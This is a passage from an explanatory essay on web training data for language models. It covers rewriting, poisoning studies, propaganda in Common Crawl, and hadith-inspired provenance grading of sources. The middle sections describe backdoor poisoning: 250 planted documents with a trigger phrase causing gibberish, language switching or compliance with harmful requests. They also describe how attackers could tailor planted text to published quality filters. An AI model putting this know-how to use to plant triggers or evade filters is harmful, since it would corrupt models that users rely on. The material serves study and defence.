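Developers can also repair poor text. Su and colleagues had a language model rewrite 403 billion tokens of their lowest-tier text in the style of Wikipedia, which produced 336 billion new tokens. They report that rewriting reduced noise and errors and improved test results. They also had their best documents rewritten in several ways to get more distinct text. NVIDIA has since extended the method to the second-highest tier. For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, it rewrote that tier of 110 Common Crawl snapshots in five ways and obtained 2.1 trillion new tokens.

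Su and colleagues seem to use "errors" to mean mainly faults of language and formatting. They chose a fairly small model because it only had to rephrase text, not supply knowledge. If a badly spelled page says that magnets cure arthritis, a faithful rewrite will repeat the claim in clear prose, which a quality filter is more likely to accept.

Even scrambled text can help. Mohri and colleagues shuffled the words within each of a set of extra web documents and added these to their 670-million-token sample. This hurt the smallest model, but a 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with the scrambled documents than without them. The exception was when they outnumbered the normal text by eight to one, and even then the model was still improving when training stopped. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still contains "France" and "Paris", so the model can learn that the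 two words belong together.

Mohri and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Kenneth Li and others, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, which argues that training on some toxic material gives a model a clearer internal representation of toxicity, so developers can remove toxic behaviour more easily in later training. If so, filtering out as much toxic text as possible may not produce the best-behaved model.

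None of these findings applies to well-written falsehoods. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model would learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if the claim appeared often enough in its training data, and that extra computing power would not prevent this. They argue that Common Crawl contains relatively little text of this kind. To check, they took exam questions from four subjects, searched the crawl for documents with matching keywords, and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each document supported or contradicted the correct answer.

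| Subject | Supporting documents per question | Contradicting documents per question |
|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 |

In the three science subjects, between 6% and 8% of the documents that took a side were wrong, whereas Jia and colleagues found 31% for the claim that vaccines cause autism. The gap is unsurprising, since few people have a reason to publish false answers to astronomy questions, and some of the supporting pages may be copies of the exam. The low figures are reassuring about textbook facts, but they are weak evidence about subjects on which people set out to persuade or deceive.

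## False and hostile pages followed from the web into models

Mohri and colleagues expected that a false claim would harm a model if it appeared often enough, which could mean in a large share of the training data or in a fixed number of documents. A bigger corpus dilutes the false claim, but this protects the model only if the harm depends on the share rather than the number.

### When the share matters

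Random corruption does more general damage as its share grows. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched language models with and without corrupted text and compared how well they predicted clean text. The damage was roughly *C*·*ε*ᵃ, where *ε* is the corrupted share of the tokens, *C* is a constant, and the exponent *a* varied with model size and training length. Halving the corrupted share would halve the damage if *a* were 1 and cut it to a quarter if *a* were 2.

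Whether a model adopts a false version of a single fact depends heavily on how many of the training statements about that fact are false and how many are true. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) gave existing models further training on statements about 52 subjects, such as the capital of France. When 10% of the statements were false, the models preferred the false answer in 5% to 9% of cases. This rose to 27% to 33% of cases when half the statements were false, and to over 55% when at least 90% were false.

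The number of false statements rose along with their share, so these results don't fully separate the two effects. But when every statement was false, models shifted visibly after about 1,000 training steps. Models trained on 10% false statements for 12,000 steps had been trained on at least as many falsehoods by the end, yet they mostly kept the right answer, probably because they were also trained on true statements.

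### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found a case in which the share of planted documents in the training data made almost no difference. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, studied poisoning, which means placing material in training data to change how a model behaves. They wanted the model to write gibberish whenever a prompt contained a particular phrase, called a trigger, and to behave normally otherwise. The planted documents did not teach false beliefs or dangerous skills.

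Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a standard 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

The likely reason is that ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger phrase. The 250 documents were a tiny share of the corpus, but they may have been the only ones that included the phrase, leaving the model with no clean examples of a different response to it.

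Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained models to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also tested fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. At this stage, they planted examples that made a model comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The number of planted examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

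Further training on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether behaviour planted in the first stage of training would survive realistic safety training. Anthropic describes the planted behaviour as low-stakes and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

### Medical falsehoods

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Daniel Alber and colleagues planted false medical statements without any trigger. They used the Pile, an open training corpus, and chose 60 medical topics that appeared in about 4.5% of its documents, according to TechSpot. They replaced a small part of the material on some topics with misinformation written by a language model. Models trained on the altered corpus produced more harmful text on those topics and on medical subjects the researchers had not targeted.

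NYU Langone, the hospital system where the work took place, reports that the risk of medical harm rose significantly even when only 0.001% of the training data was false. The size of the effect is less clear. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a later review, says that harmful completions increased by 4.8%, while TechSpot says that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information. These figures may both be right, because the first is an increase and the second is an overall rate.

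The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks. A developer who relied on those scores, or who judged a quality filter by similar tests, would have missed the problem. Alber's team also built a program that checks a model's answers against a database of medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, but nearly one in five of its warnings was a false alarm.

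Alber and colleagues described the danger in terms of a share of the training data, and estimated that corrupting a model trained on two trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles. The 250-document result doesn't show that fewer would be enough, because a medical falsehood, unlike a trigger phrase, competes with accurate pages.

### What a random sample can't rule out

Suppose that 250 documents would also be enough to plant a working trigger in a corpus of a billion documents, which is larger than any that Souly and colleagues tested. The planted documents would make up 0.000025% of the corpus. By the 3/*n* rule, an auditor would have to find none of them in a random sample of 12 million documents to be 95% confident that the planted share was below that level.

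The auditor needs to check about 1.2% of the corpus (3 divided by 250), whatever its size, so the auditor's work would grow with the corpus while the attacker's stayed the same. For the 23.2 billion documents that passed CuraWeb's filters, the auditor would need to check 278 million.

Human checkers couldn't check 12 million documents, which would take them about 1.7 million hours, or more than 900 working years, at the pace of Dolezal and colleagues' fact-checkers. An AI checker would be faster, but if it wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand, it would raise about 12,000 false alarms in a sample containing, on average, three planted documents. It would also have to be able to recognise those three.

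Whether such a corpus is safe depends on how people use the model. A pupil asking about rivers is unlikely ever to type the trigger, but a company that uses the same model to process emails from strangers is at greater risk, because anyone who knows the phrase can send it. Random sampling is a poor way to find a few hundred hostile documents. Searching for suspicious patterns is more promising, and Anthropic thinks defenders have some advantage because they can inspect the data and the trained model after the attacker has chosen what to plant.

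### Text that visitors add to other people's pages

Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training data. On the web, planted text would first have to reach a crawler and then pass the filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text that outsiders add to public comment sections could do both. They used stored Common Crawl pages and posted nothing on real websites.

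Researchers found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages. When they replaced the comments in stored copies with their own text, 71.9% of it survived text extraction, and about 5.5% of those cases then passed the filters behind the Dolma 3 corpus. Multiplying the three rates gives an estimated 0.13% of crawled pages that could carry an outsider's text into the corpus. This estimate doesn't measure how many pages contain hostile text now.

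Graf and colleagues point out that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of Dolma 3's documents. That figure is not directly comparable with the 0.13% for comments, which is a share of pages before filtering rather than of the final corpus. Filters remove most pages, so a comparable figure for comments would probably be higher than 0.13%.

The estimate could also be too high, because many sites may have protections against automated comments that don't show in a stored page. It comes from one set of filters, and large AI companies may crawl and filter differently. Graf and colleagues acknowledge all of these limits.

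To test whether such text would affect a model, they then trained models on web text containing traces of material that favoured one name over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and measured how often each model preferred the favoured name. Models trained without the planted text did so slightly more than half the time. Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so one can calculate how many planted tokens its training data contained.

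| Model size (parameters) | Planted share of tokens | Planted tokens (calculated) | Shift towards the favoured name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

In each pair of rows, the planted share differs tenfold, but the number of planted tokens and the size of the shift are similar. This fits the 250-document result, although model size also changes between the rows. Few web pages argue that Renault is better than Citroën, so the planted text probably had little competition here too.

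Most of the effect disappeared from the larger models when Graf and colleagues trained them to follow instructions. At a planted share of 0.1%, the shift in the 65-million-parameter model fell from 18.6 points to 7.4. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, it fell from 19.0 to 2.6. This is reassuring because commercial models are much larger, but a trend across five small models may not continue.

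Graf and colleagues also studied the effect of having a language model rewrite web text, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron. Rewriting removed the signal from planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims.

### From the crawl into the model

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian state media and Telegram posts in bulk. By late October 2026, the research group CheckFirst had collected more than 15 million of the network's articles in 47 languages (Nelly P., 2026, *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset*). The network was adding about 18,000 articles a day.

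The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the American think tank the Atlantic Council, published *Pravda in the pipeline* in April 2026. It found 37 English-language Pravda articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release of Common Crawl has about two billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in one release, they would make up 0.002% of it. They could still be a large share of the pages on an obscure subject that matters to Russian foreign policy.

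DFRLab tested whether propaganda had reached Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta that had not been trained to act as a chatbot. The researchers gave it the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it continued with the original words. They couldn't test the Pravda network properly because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the network's articles existed.

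In January 2023, RT, the Russian state broadcaster, published an article that made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl archived it at least 17 times that year, and in a test the model reproduced it almost word for word. The model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages.

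Meta's filters may have removed those pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising the text, since models memorise repeated text more easily. A model can also learn a claim without being able to reproduce any article that makes it, so the test can't rule out that Reliable Russian News had an influence.

Llama's recitation of the RT article also does not show that it would repeat the article's claims to someone who asked about the laboratories, because a model trained only to continue text will produce a continuation of whatever it is given. DFRLab has good evidence that the article, or a copy of it, was in the training data, but its claim that Pravda's presence in Common Crawl will "almost certainly skew" future models is a prediction.

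Some archived pages can't influence a model. DFRLab also examined Glassbridge, a network of sites that distributes Chinese state media. Common Crawl had indexed many of its pages, but their text loads only when a browser runs a script, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts. The copies DFRLab spot-checked contained no article text.

Chatbots can also pick up propaganda without poisoned training data, by searching the web while they answer. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four chatbots with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. Only 5% of the responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, according to a summary by UTS (2025). GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), which deliberately covered topics with little or no mainstream coverage, found that two models repeated contested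 or false claims in about 70% of their answers. Alyukov and colleagues also attribute most of the Kremlin-linked references they found to a lack of credible pages, which is another case of a falsehood doing more harm when nothing competes with it.

### When answers don't predict decisions

The simplest way to check whether a falsehood has affected a model is to ask the model about it, but *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, October 2026) showed that this check can give both false positives and false negatives.

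They trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and matching models on the true versions. They used the models in a guessing game. Each game has a board of eight cities that the model can't see. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and a rule picks the city that best fits its answers. The rule never changes, so any change in the choice must come from the model.

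When Tian and Rizoiu compared the two capitals directly, the models favoured the false one 95.8% to 100% of the time. In the game, the answers led to the false capital on only 2.7% to 21.3% of boards, 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more than for the truthfully trained models. Someone who asked only the direct question would have overestimated how often the falsehood led to the false capital in the game.

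After a smaller dose of false statements, one model still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those 15 cases nevertheless accounted for 12 of the 18 boards on which its choice had changed from the true capital to the false one. Two models trained on true statements differed from each other in this way on only one or two boards.

Correcting the falsehood didn't always fix the decisions. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu retrained models that had learned false capitals in place of true ones, this time on the right answers. The models then favoured the true capital at least 96.4% of the time, but they chose correctly in the game on only 10.8% of boards, slightly worse than guessing. Truthfully trained models that received the same correction chose correctly on 88.4% of boards.

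The poisoned models chose the false capitals on only 25 of 825 boards, so they had not retained them. Their yes-or-no answers had become nearly random. The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, which is closer to what happens on the web, and game accuracy after correction was then 82.7%. Both experiments used a single model with three training runs, so the size of the effect could easily differ elsewhere.

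Tian and Rizoiu found a related problem when they trained models on real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Arson arrests came up in 15 of 36 answers after training on the posts, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183, so an auditor who searched for it would have missed the other eight.

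When the number in the posts was changed to 24 "arrests for arson", models trained on them still falsely asserted such arrests in 58.3% of their answers. The main bushfire experiment can't show how common the problem is in commercial models, because the posts made up 1.76% of the extra training text, far more than one campaign is likely to supply to a web corpus.

### Imitating what selectors look for

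Forgers of hadith knew that critics looked for a good chain of narrators, so some attached respected names to invented sayings. People who want to influence models can exploit a quality filter in a similar way, because it scores certain kinds of wording highly and anyone can write a falsehood in that style.

The developers of open corpora publish their filters, and Graf and colleagues warn that attackers could use them to refine what they plant. It is still unclear how much this would help. The comments Graf and colleagues planted passed the filters 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the ordinary comments they replaced, so the text didn't need much disguise. Secret filters would be harder to evade, but outsiders couldn't check what they remove. DFRLab could trace the Pravda articles only because Common Crawl is public.

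A site can also look more reputable because reputable sites link to it. CheckFirst found more than 1,900 links to Pravda sites in 44 language editions of Wikipedia in March 2025. Some editors may have added them in good faith, but a crawler or filter that treats a link from Wikipedia as a sign of quality would still rate the Pravda sites more highly. DFRLab thinks Common Crawl collected more Pravda pages from November 2024 because its crawler had begun to rate the domain as more valuable.

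Hadith critics compared a report with what other people had independently transmitted, a defence that didn't depend on appearances. A web auditor can make a similar comparison, but has to work out which sources are independent. CheckFirst counts 88 websites in the Pravda network, and they copy from many of the same Telegram channels and state news agencies. If all 88 carry a story from the Russian news agency TASS, the auditor has one source for it.

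## Grading sources instead of choosing a trusted core

Hadith critics compiled selective collections like al-Bukhari's, but they also kept many reports they didn't trust, along with the chains of transmission and their opinions of the people in them. A later scholar who disagreed with a verdict could therefore judge the report again. By contrast, a model trained on filtered web text gets no sign of which documents barely passed the filter.

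### Raja's framework

In July 2026 Raja, an independent researcher, turned the critics' practice into a design for knowledge bases in which AI agents extract claims from documents, reconcile them and use them to answer questions. The design is not a method for building training corpora.

A "narrator" in this framework is anything that originates, changes or passes on a claim, such as a textbook, a program that extracts its text, a language model that summarises it or a human editor. Every claim has an ordered list of its narrators. A register records each narrator as reliable, acceptable, weak or rejected. Each narrator is graded separately for each subject, because a model can be good at dates and bad at equations. A new version of a model starts without a grade.

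A chain gets the grade of its worst narrator. If the extraction program drops a minus sign, an excellent model later in the chain can't be relied on to restore it. Raja lets a model that rewrites text repair earlier damage, but only up to the model's own grade and only if another chain supports the repair. A chain with a missing step counts as weak. A claim can move up a grade if independent chains also support it and at least one of those chains is good enough on its own.

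The system checks content separately, by comparing each new claim with the existing knowledge base. The two results together determine what happens to the claim.

| Chain | Claim fits the knowledge base | Claim contradicts it | Checker can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, all narrators reliable | Use it | Send to a human reviewer | Use it with a caveat |
| Complete, some narrators ungraded or middling | Use it with a caveat | Hold for review | Hold for review |
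| Incomplete, or with a weak narrator | Hold until another chain supports it | Quarantine | Hold for review |
| Includes a rejected narrator | Reject | Reject | Reject |

Suppose the knowledge base defines momentum as mass times velocity, and a new claim gives a photon's momentum as Planck's constant divided by its wavelength. The two conflict because a photon has no mass. A human reviewer would label the first formula as classical physics and the second as quantum physics. In an early trial on physics textbooks, Raja's prototype found 19 contradictions, but all 19 were of this kind, with neither statement wrong, so the trial doesn't show that the content check can find errors.

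### The test on 20,000 claims

Raja then took 20,000 claims from two sets of physics textbooks and simulated passing them through a text scraper and a language model. Each of the two scrapers and two models damaged a fixed share of the claims, for example by flipping a sign or swapping digits. Raja used 30% of the claims to work out grades and the other 14,001 to test the system. With five subjects and ten repetitions, each narrator could receive 50 grades.

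| Simulated narrator | Claims damaged | Grade earned |
|---|---|---|
| Newer scraper | 1% | Reliable, 50 times out of 50 |
| Better model | 2% | Acceptable, 50 out of 50 |
| Worse model | 15% | Rejected, 49 out of 50 |
| Older scraper | 18% | None |

The register recovered three of the four grades and missed the worst narrator. Raja's explanation is that the older scraper appeared too rarely in the first batch to be graded. This is puzzling because, according to the paper, each claim was assigned a scraper uniformly at random, which should have given the older one about half of them. Still, a source that supplies few claims can be unreliable for a long time before anyone has enough evidence to notice.

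The system quarantined all 4,057 claims that had a rejected narrator in their chain. This shows that the software follows its rule, but the rule is crude. The worse model left 85% of its claims intact, and the scraper before it left either 99% or 82% intact, so between 70% and 84% of the quarantined claims were probably undamaged. Hadith critics would probably have called a narrator with a 15% error rate weak and kept his reports to corroborate other people's.

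None of the claims the system released were damaged, but in the main comparison it never released more than 4.8% of the claims. A simple alternative released 90%, and 16.1% of those were damaged. Raja declines to say which did better, because the two never released the same share. The system's perfect record is also partly due to the simulated human reviewer, which never made a mistake.

Coverage was low mainly because the content checker only compared overlapping words and returned no verdict on most real sentences, so claims with decent chains were held for review. In a separate run, making the register slower to downgrade narrators raised coverage to 10%, but the register then recovered none of the four grades. These results come from one author's test with artificial errors, and they don't show whether such a system can let through enough good material to be useful.

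### When a second chain adds little

The rule about independent chains rests on arithmetic. If two chains are each wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. With *n* independent chains that are each wrong with probability *p*, all of them are wrong with probability *p*ⁿ. But if both chains faithfully copy one source that is wrong 20% of the time, both are wrong 20% of the time.

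Most real cases fall in between. Suppose the chains share a source that is wrong 10% of the time, and each chain adds enough mistakes of its own to be wrong 20% of the time.

| Relation between the chains | Two chains both wrong | Five chains all wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4% | 0.03% |
| Shared source wrong 10% of the time, plus separate mistakes | 11% | 10% |
| Faithful copies of one source | 20% | 20% |

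In the middle row, extra chains remove the separate mistakes but can never get below the 10% that comes from the shared source.

A reader usually wants to know how often a claim is wrong when two sources agree on it. If two independent chains are each right 80% of the time, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, about 6% of the answers they agree on are therefore wrong. If a mistake is equally likely to take any of ten forms, the share falls to about 0.6%, because independent mistakes rarely match. So when two pages give the same wrong birthday for a minor poet, probably one copied the other or both copied the same source.

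If 200 newspapers print a news agency's story, a single chain of transmission leads to the agency and then splits into 200 short branches. Deduplication can catch many of these copies because their wording is nearly the same. But a publisher can use AI to turn one press release into 200 articles that hardly share a sentence, and software that compares wording would count them as 200 sources.

Raja's independence check tests whether chains share a narrator, a model family or an original source. It works only when the chains record this information, and Raja acknowledges that two separate sources repeating the same received mistake would pass. Historians face a similar problem with common links in hadith, where many chains turn out to run through one person.

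Raja tested the corroboration rule on matching statements from the English and Simple English editions of Wikipedia, and it upgraded all 603 pairs. Editors often write Simple English articles by simplifying the English ones, so a strict check should have rejected many of those pairs. The rule correctly rejected eight cases that Raja had designed to fail. In a better test, on two physics textbooks by different authors, the rule upgraded all 104 matching pairs, but Raja included no cases that it should have rejected.

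### Source labels in training data

A developer could apply the same idea to training by labelling documents with their sources, in the hope that the model will learn which ones to trust. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on invented biographies. One-eighth of the text was useful and repeated each person's details 100 times. The rest was junk, consisting of biographies of so many other people that the models rarely saw the same one twice. The junk reduced how much useful knowledge the models could store by a factor of up to 20. When every useful document began with a special marker, the reduction was only a factor of two.

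Allen-Zhu and Li compare the marker to a site name such as wikipedia.org, and conclude that models can learn on their own which sites are rich in knowledge. But the junk in their experiment consisted of facts that appeared too rarely to be worth learning, rather than false claims. The experiment therefore tested whether a label helps a model focus on repeated material, and did not test whether it helps a model reject falsehoods.

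Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) used real web pages in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They put the site's name before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without it. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests, compared with 55.7% for a model trained without site names. The model trained without site names needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score.

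Replacing each name with a random string worked just as well, so the benefit didn't depend on prior knowledge of Wikipedia. Gao and colleagues think the models may still have learned during training that pages under one string were more useful than pages under another. They think it equally possible that the labels merely help a model organise its training text, without ranking it by quality.

Labels that more closely resemble a critic's grade have helped less. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses on 60 billion tokens matched ordinary training on 100 billion, while scores for educational quality brought no noticeable gain. *Beyond URLs* (2025) suggests that the scores were too coarse, since only fine-grained labels sped up training.

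Developers already use such labels. The report on *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a large open model, describes putting each document's type, language, domain and source before its text. Labels can also teach a model which answer is correct in which place. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on news articles labelled with web address, country and continent, then asked questions whose answers differ between countries, such as which agency publishes the census. A 3-billion-parameter model switched its preference correctly in 24.1% of pairs, compared with 21.4% for a model trained without labels but given the same location details in the question.

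### Do models learn to discount a poor source?

A source label such as 4chan.org helps a model predict what people write on 4chan, but doesn't directly train it to treat their claims as less reliable. The model can learn to discount the site only if other documents contradict what people write there.

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which famous people were given meaningless aliases. The researchers trained a model on statements linking each alias to a person, each beginning with one of two random tags. Statements with the first tag always matched the questions and answers elsewhere in the training data, while statements with the second never did. The researchers then trained the model on new statements, some with each tag, that it could not check against other data. The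 model absorbed more from those with the first tag.

The difference was small but statistically clear over 20 runs, and it was larger in bigger models. But when the researchers asked the model directly which person was behind an alias, it did better on statements with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag, and they couldn't explain why.

An explicit warning doesn't reliably protect a model either. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained models on documents containing false claims, with notices at the top saying the contents were false. The notices weakened the models' belief in egregious claims but not in plausible ones, which a developer would most want to label.

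Models can also rely too heavily on a label. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, trained models from three families on multiple-choice questions where the note "(Reward: 5)" always marked the right option. When they moved the note to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time. The nonsense word "Florp" had the same effect. Without any note, the models still averaged 72% to 78% accuracy, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. On a science test, one model followed the note to a wrong answer in 95% of cases when the note had always been right in training, but in only about 5% when it had been right half the time.

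These experiments trained models on labels, but commercial models also retrieve sources when they search the web. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a named news site gave a different figure. How much a model changed its answer had a correlation of only 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. The newest model tested, GPT-5, is now well out of date, but newer and larger models in the study used reliability no better than older and smaller ones.

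Ashkinaze and colleagues assigned the figures to sites at random, so a model lost no accuracy by ignoring the source. When asked to rate the sites, the models gave scores that correlated moderately (0.41) with an index built from professional ratings. They had some information about the sites but mostly failed to use it, though asking for the rating first helped.

Models respond more clearly to explicitly stated reliability, though not always sensibly. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) swapped "high" and "low" reliability labels on the same evidence, and five models' confidence and searching changed as expected in 49 of 50 comparisons. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), Google's open model Gemma followed a source to a wrong answer 1.3% of the time when the prompt described the source as 20% reliable, and 58.6% of the time at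 90%. GPT-5.4 changed little. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models moved towards a source's answer even when the prompt described the source as right 0% of the time.

A developer therefore can't assume that a model trained on labelled text will discount the bad sources. The best evidence that models learn to do so is a small effect in an artificial task, and a model that does learn from labels can also be misled by false ones.

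### Tracing an answer to training text

Provenance can also help people check an answer after the model has given it. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, which develops the open Olmo models, released OLMoTrace. The tool searches the trillions of tokens in the model's training data for long word-for-word matches with its answer and shows the documents that contain them. This is possible only because the institute publishes its training data.

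A match proves only that the words were in the data. The model may not have got them from that document, since the same sentence may appear on a thousand pages and the model may have learned the fact from a differently worded one. The matched sentence may also be false. The absence of a match proves even less, since a model can pass on a false claim without its telltale details, as in Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment.

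Some researchers have tried to make models name their sources. Gao and colleagues mention 2024 work by Muhammad Khalifa and others, who added an identifier to the end of each training document so that a model could learn to link facts to documents. The identifier a model gives is still a prediction, and someone would need to open the document to check it.

### Google's attempt to score sites by their facts

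*Knowledge-Based Trust*, a 2015 paper by Google researchers, proposed grading websites by their accuracy. Search engines had traditionally judged a page largely by the links to it. The new method automatically extracted facts from a site and rated the site trustworthy if few of them were false, according to the abstract quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Fact Rank* (2015). An apparent error could come from the site or from the extraction software, so the researchers estimated both error rates together. Hadith critics faced a similar problem when they had to decide whether a student or his teacher had made a mistake.

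According to WGBH's *what if web search results were based on accuracy* (2015), researchers used 2.8 billion facts to score more than 119 million sources. In one sample, only 20 of 85 factually correct sites ranked highly under Google's existing popularity-based system, so popularity was a poor guide to accuracy.

Google did not put the method into its search engine at the time. A spokesperson quoted by Communications of the ACM called it research and said there were no specific plans to use it. Search Engine Journal noted that the paper listed at least five problems to solve before anyone could apply the method to billions of pages. There is no public sign that Google later adopted it under that name. Newer scores often rely on reputation instead. For example, *CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) builds an open set of credibility scores partly from existing lists of unreliable sites.

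### Pages without a recorded chain

Most web pages have no chain to grade, so under Raja's rules nearly everything on the web would count as weak. Corroboration wouldn't help much, because at least one of the supporting chains has to be better than weak.

One reply is to grade sites, since the site is a link in the chain of transmission that most pages do have. This would cover a lot of text. Gao and colleagues found that the 2% of site names with more than 100 documents each accounted for 65% of their corpus, and auditors could check a sample of claims from each of these sites. But a single grade for a forum with a million users would cover many different narrators, and the other 98% of sites offer much less evidence. A site that gets 18% of its claims wrong has a 37% chance of passing a check of five claims without an error.

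Another reply is to start keeping records now. Raja argues that recording each step as it happens takes almost no effort, whereas nobody can fully reconstruct the steps later. Corpus builders control several links in the chain, including the extraction software, the filter and any model that rewrites the text. When NVIDIA used a model to rewrite web pages, that model became a narrator in the chain, and a label could include its version. Such records would help developers find errors they had introduced, but not errors already on the page.

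Names also have to be matched to the right people. Haque and Islam report that software still has trouble doing this for hadith chains, and that larger models have not solved the problem. Web pages with pseudonyms or invented bylines would be harder still. Once a good source label leads developers to trust a page more, or models to give it more weight, people will have a reason to fake the label.
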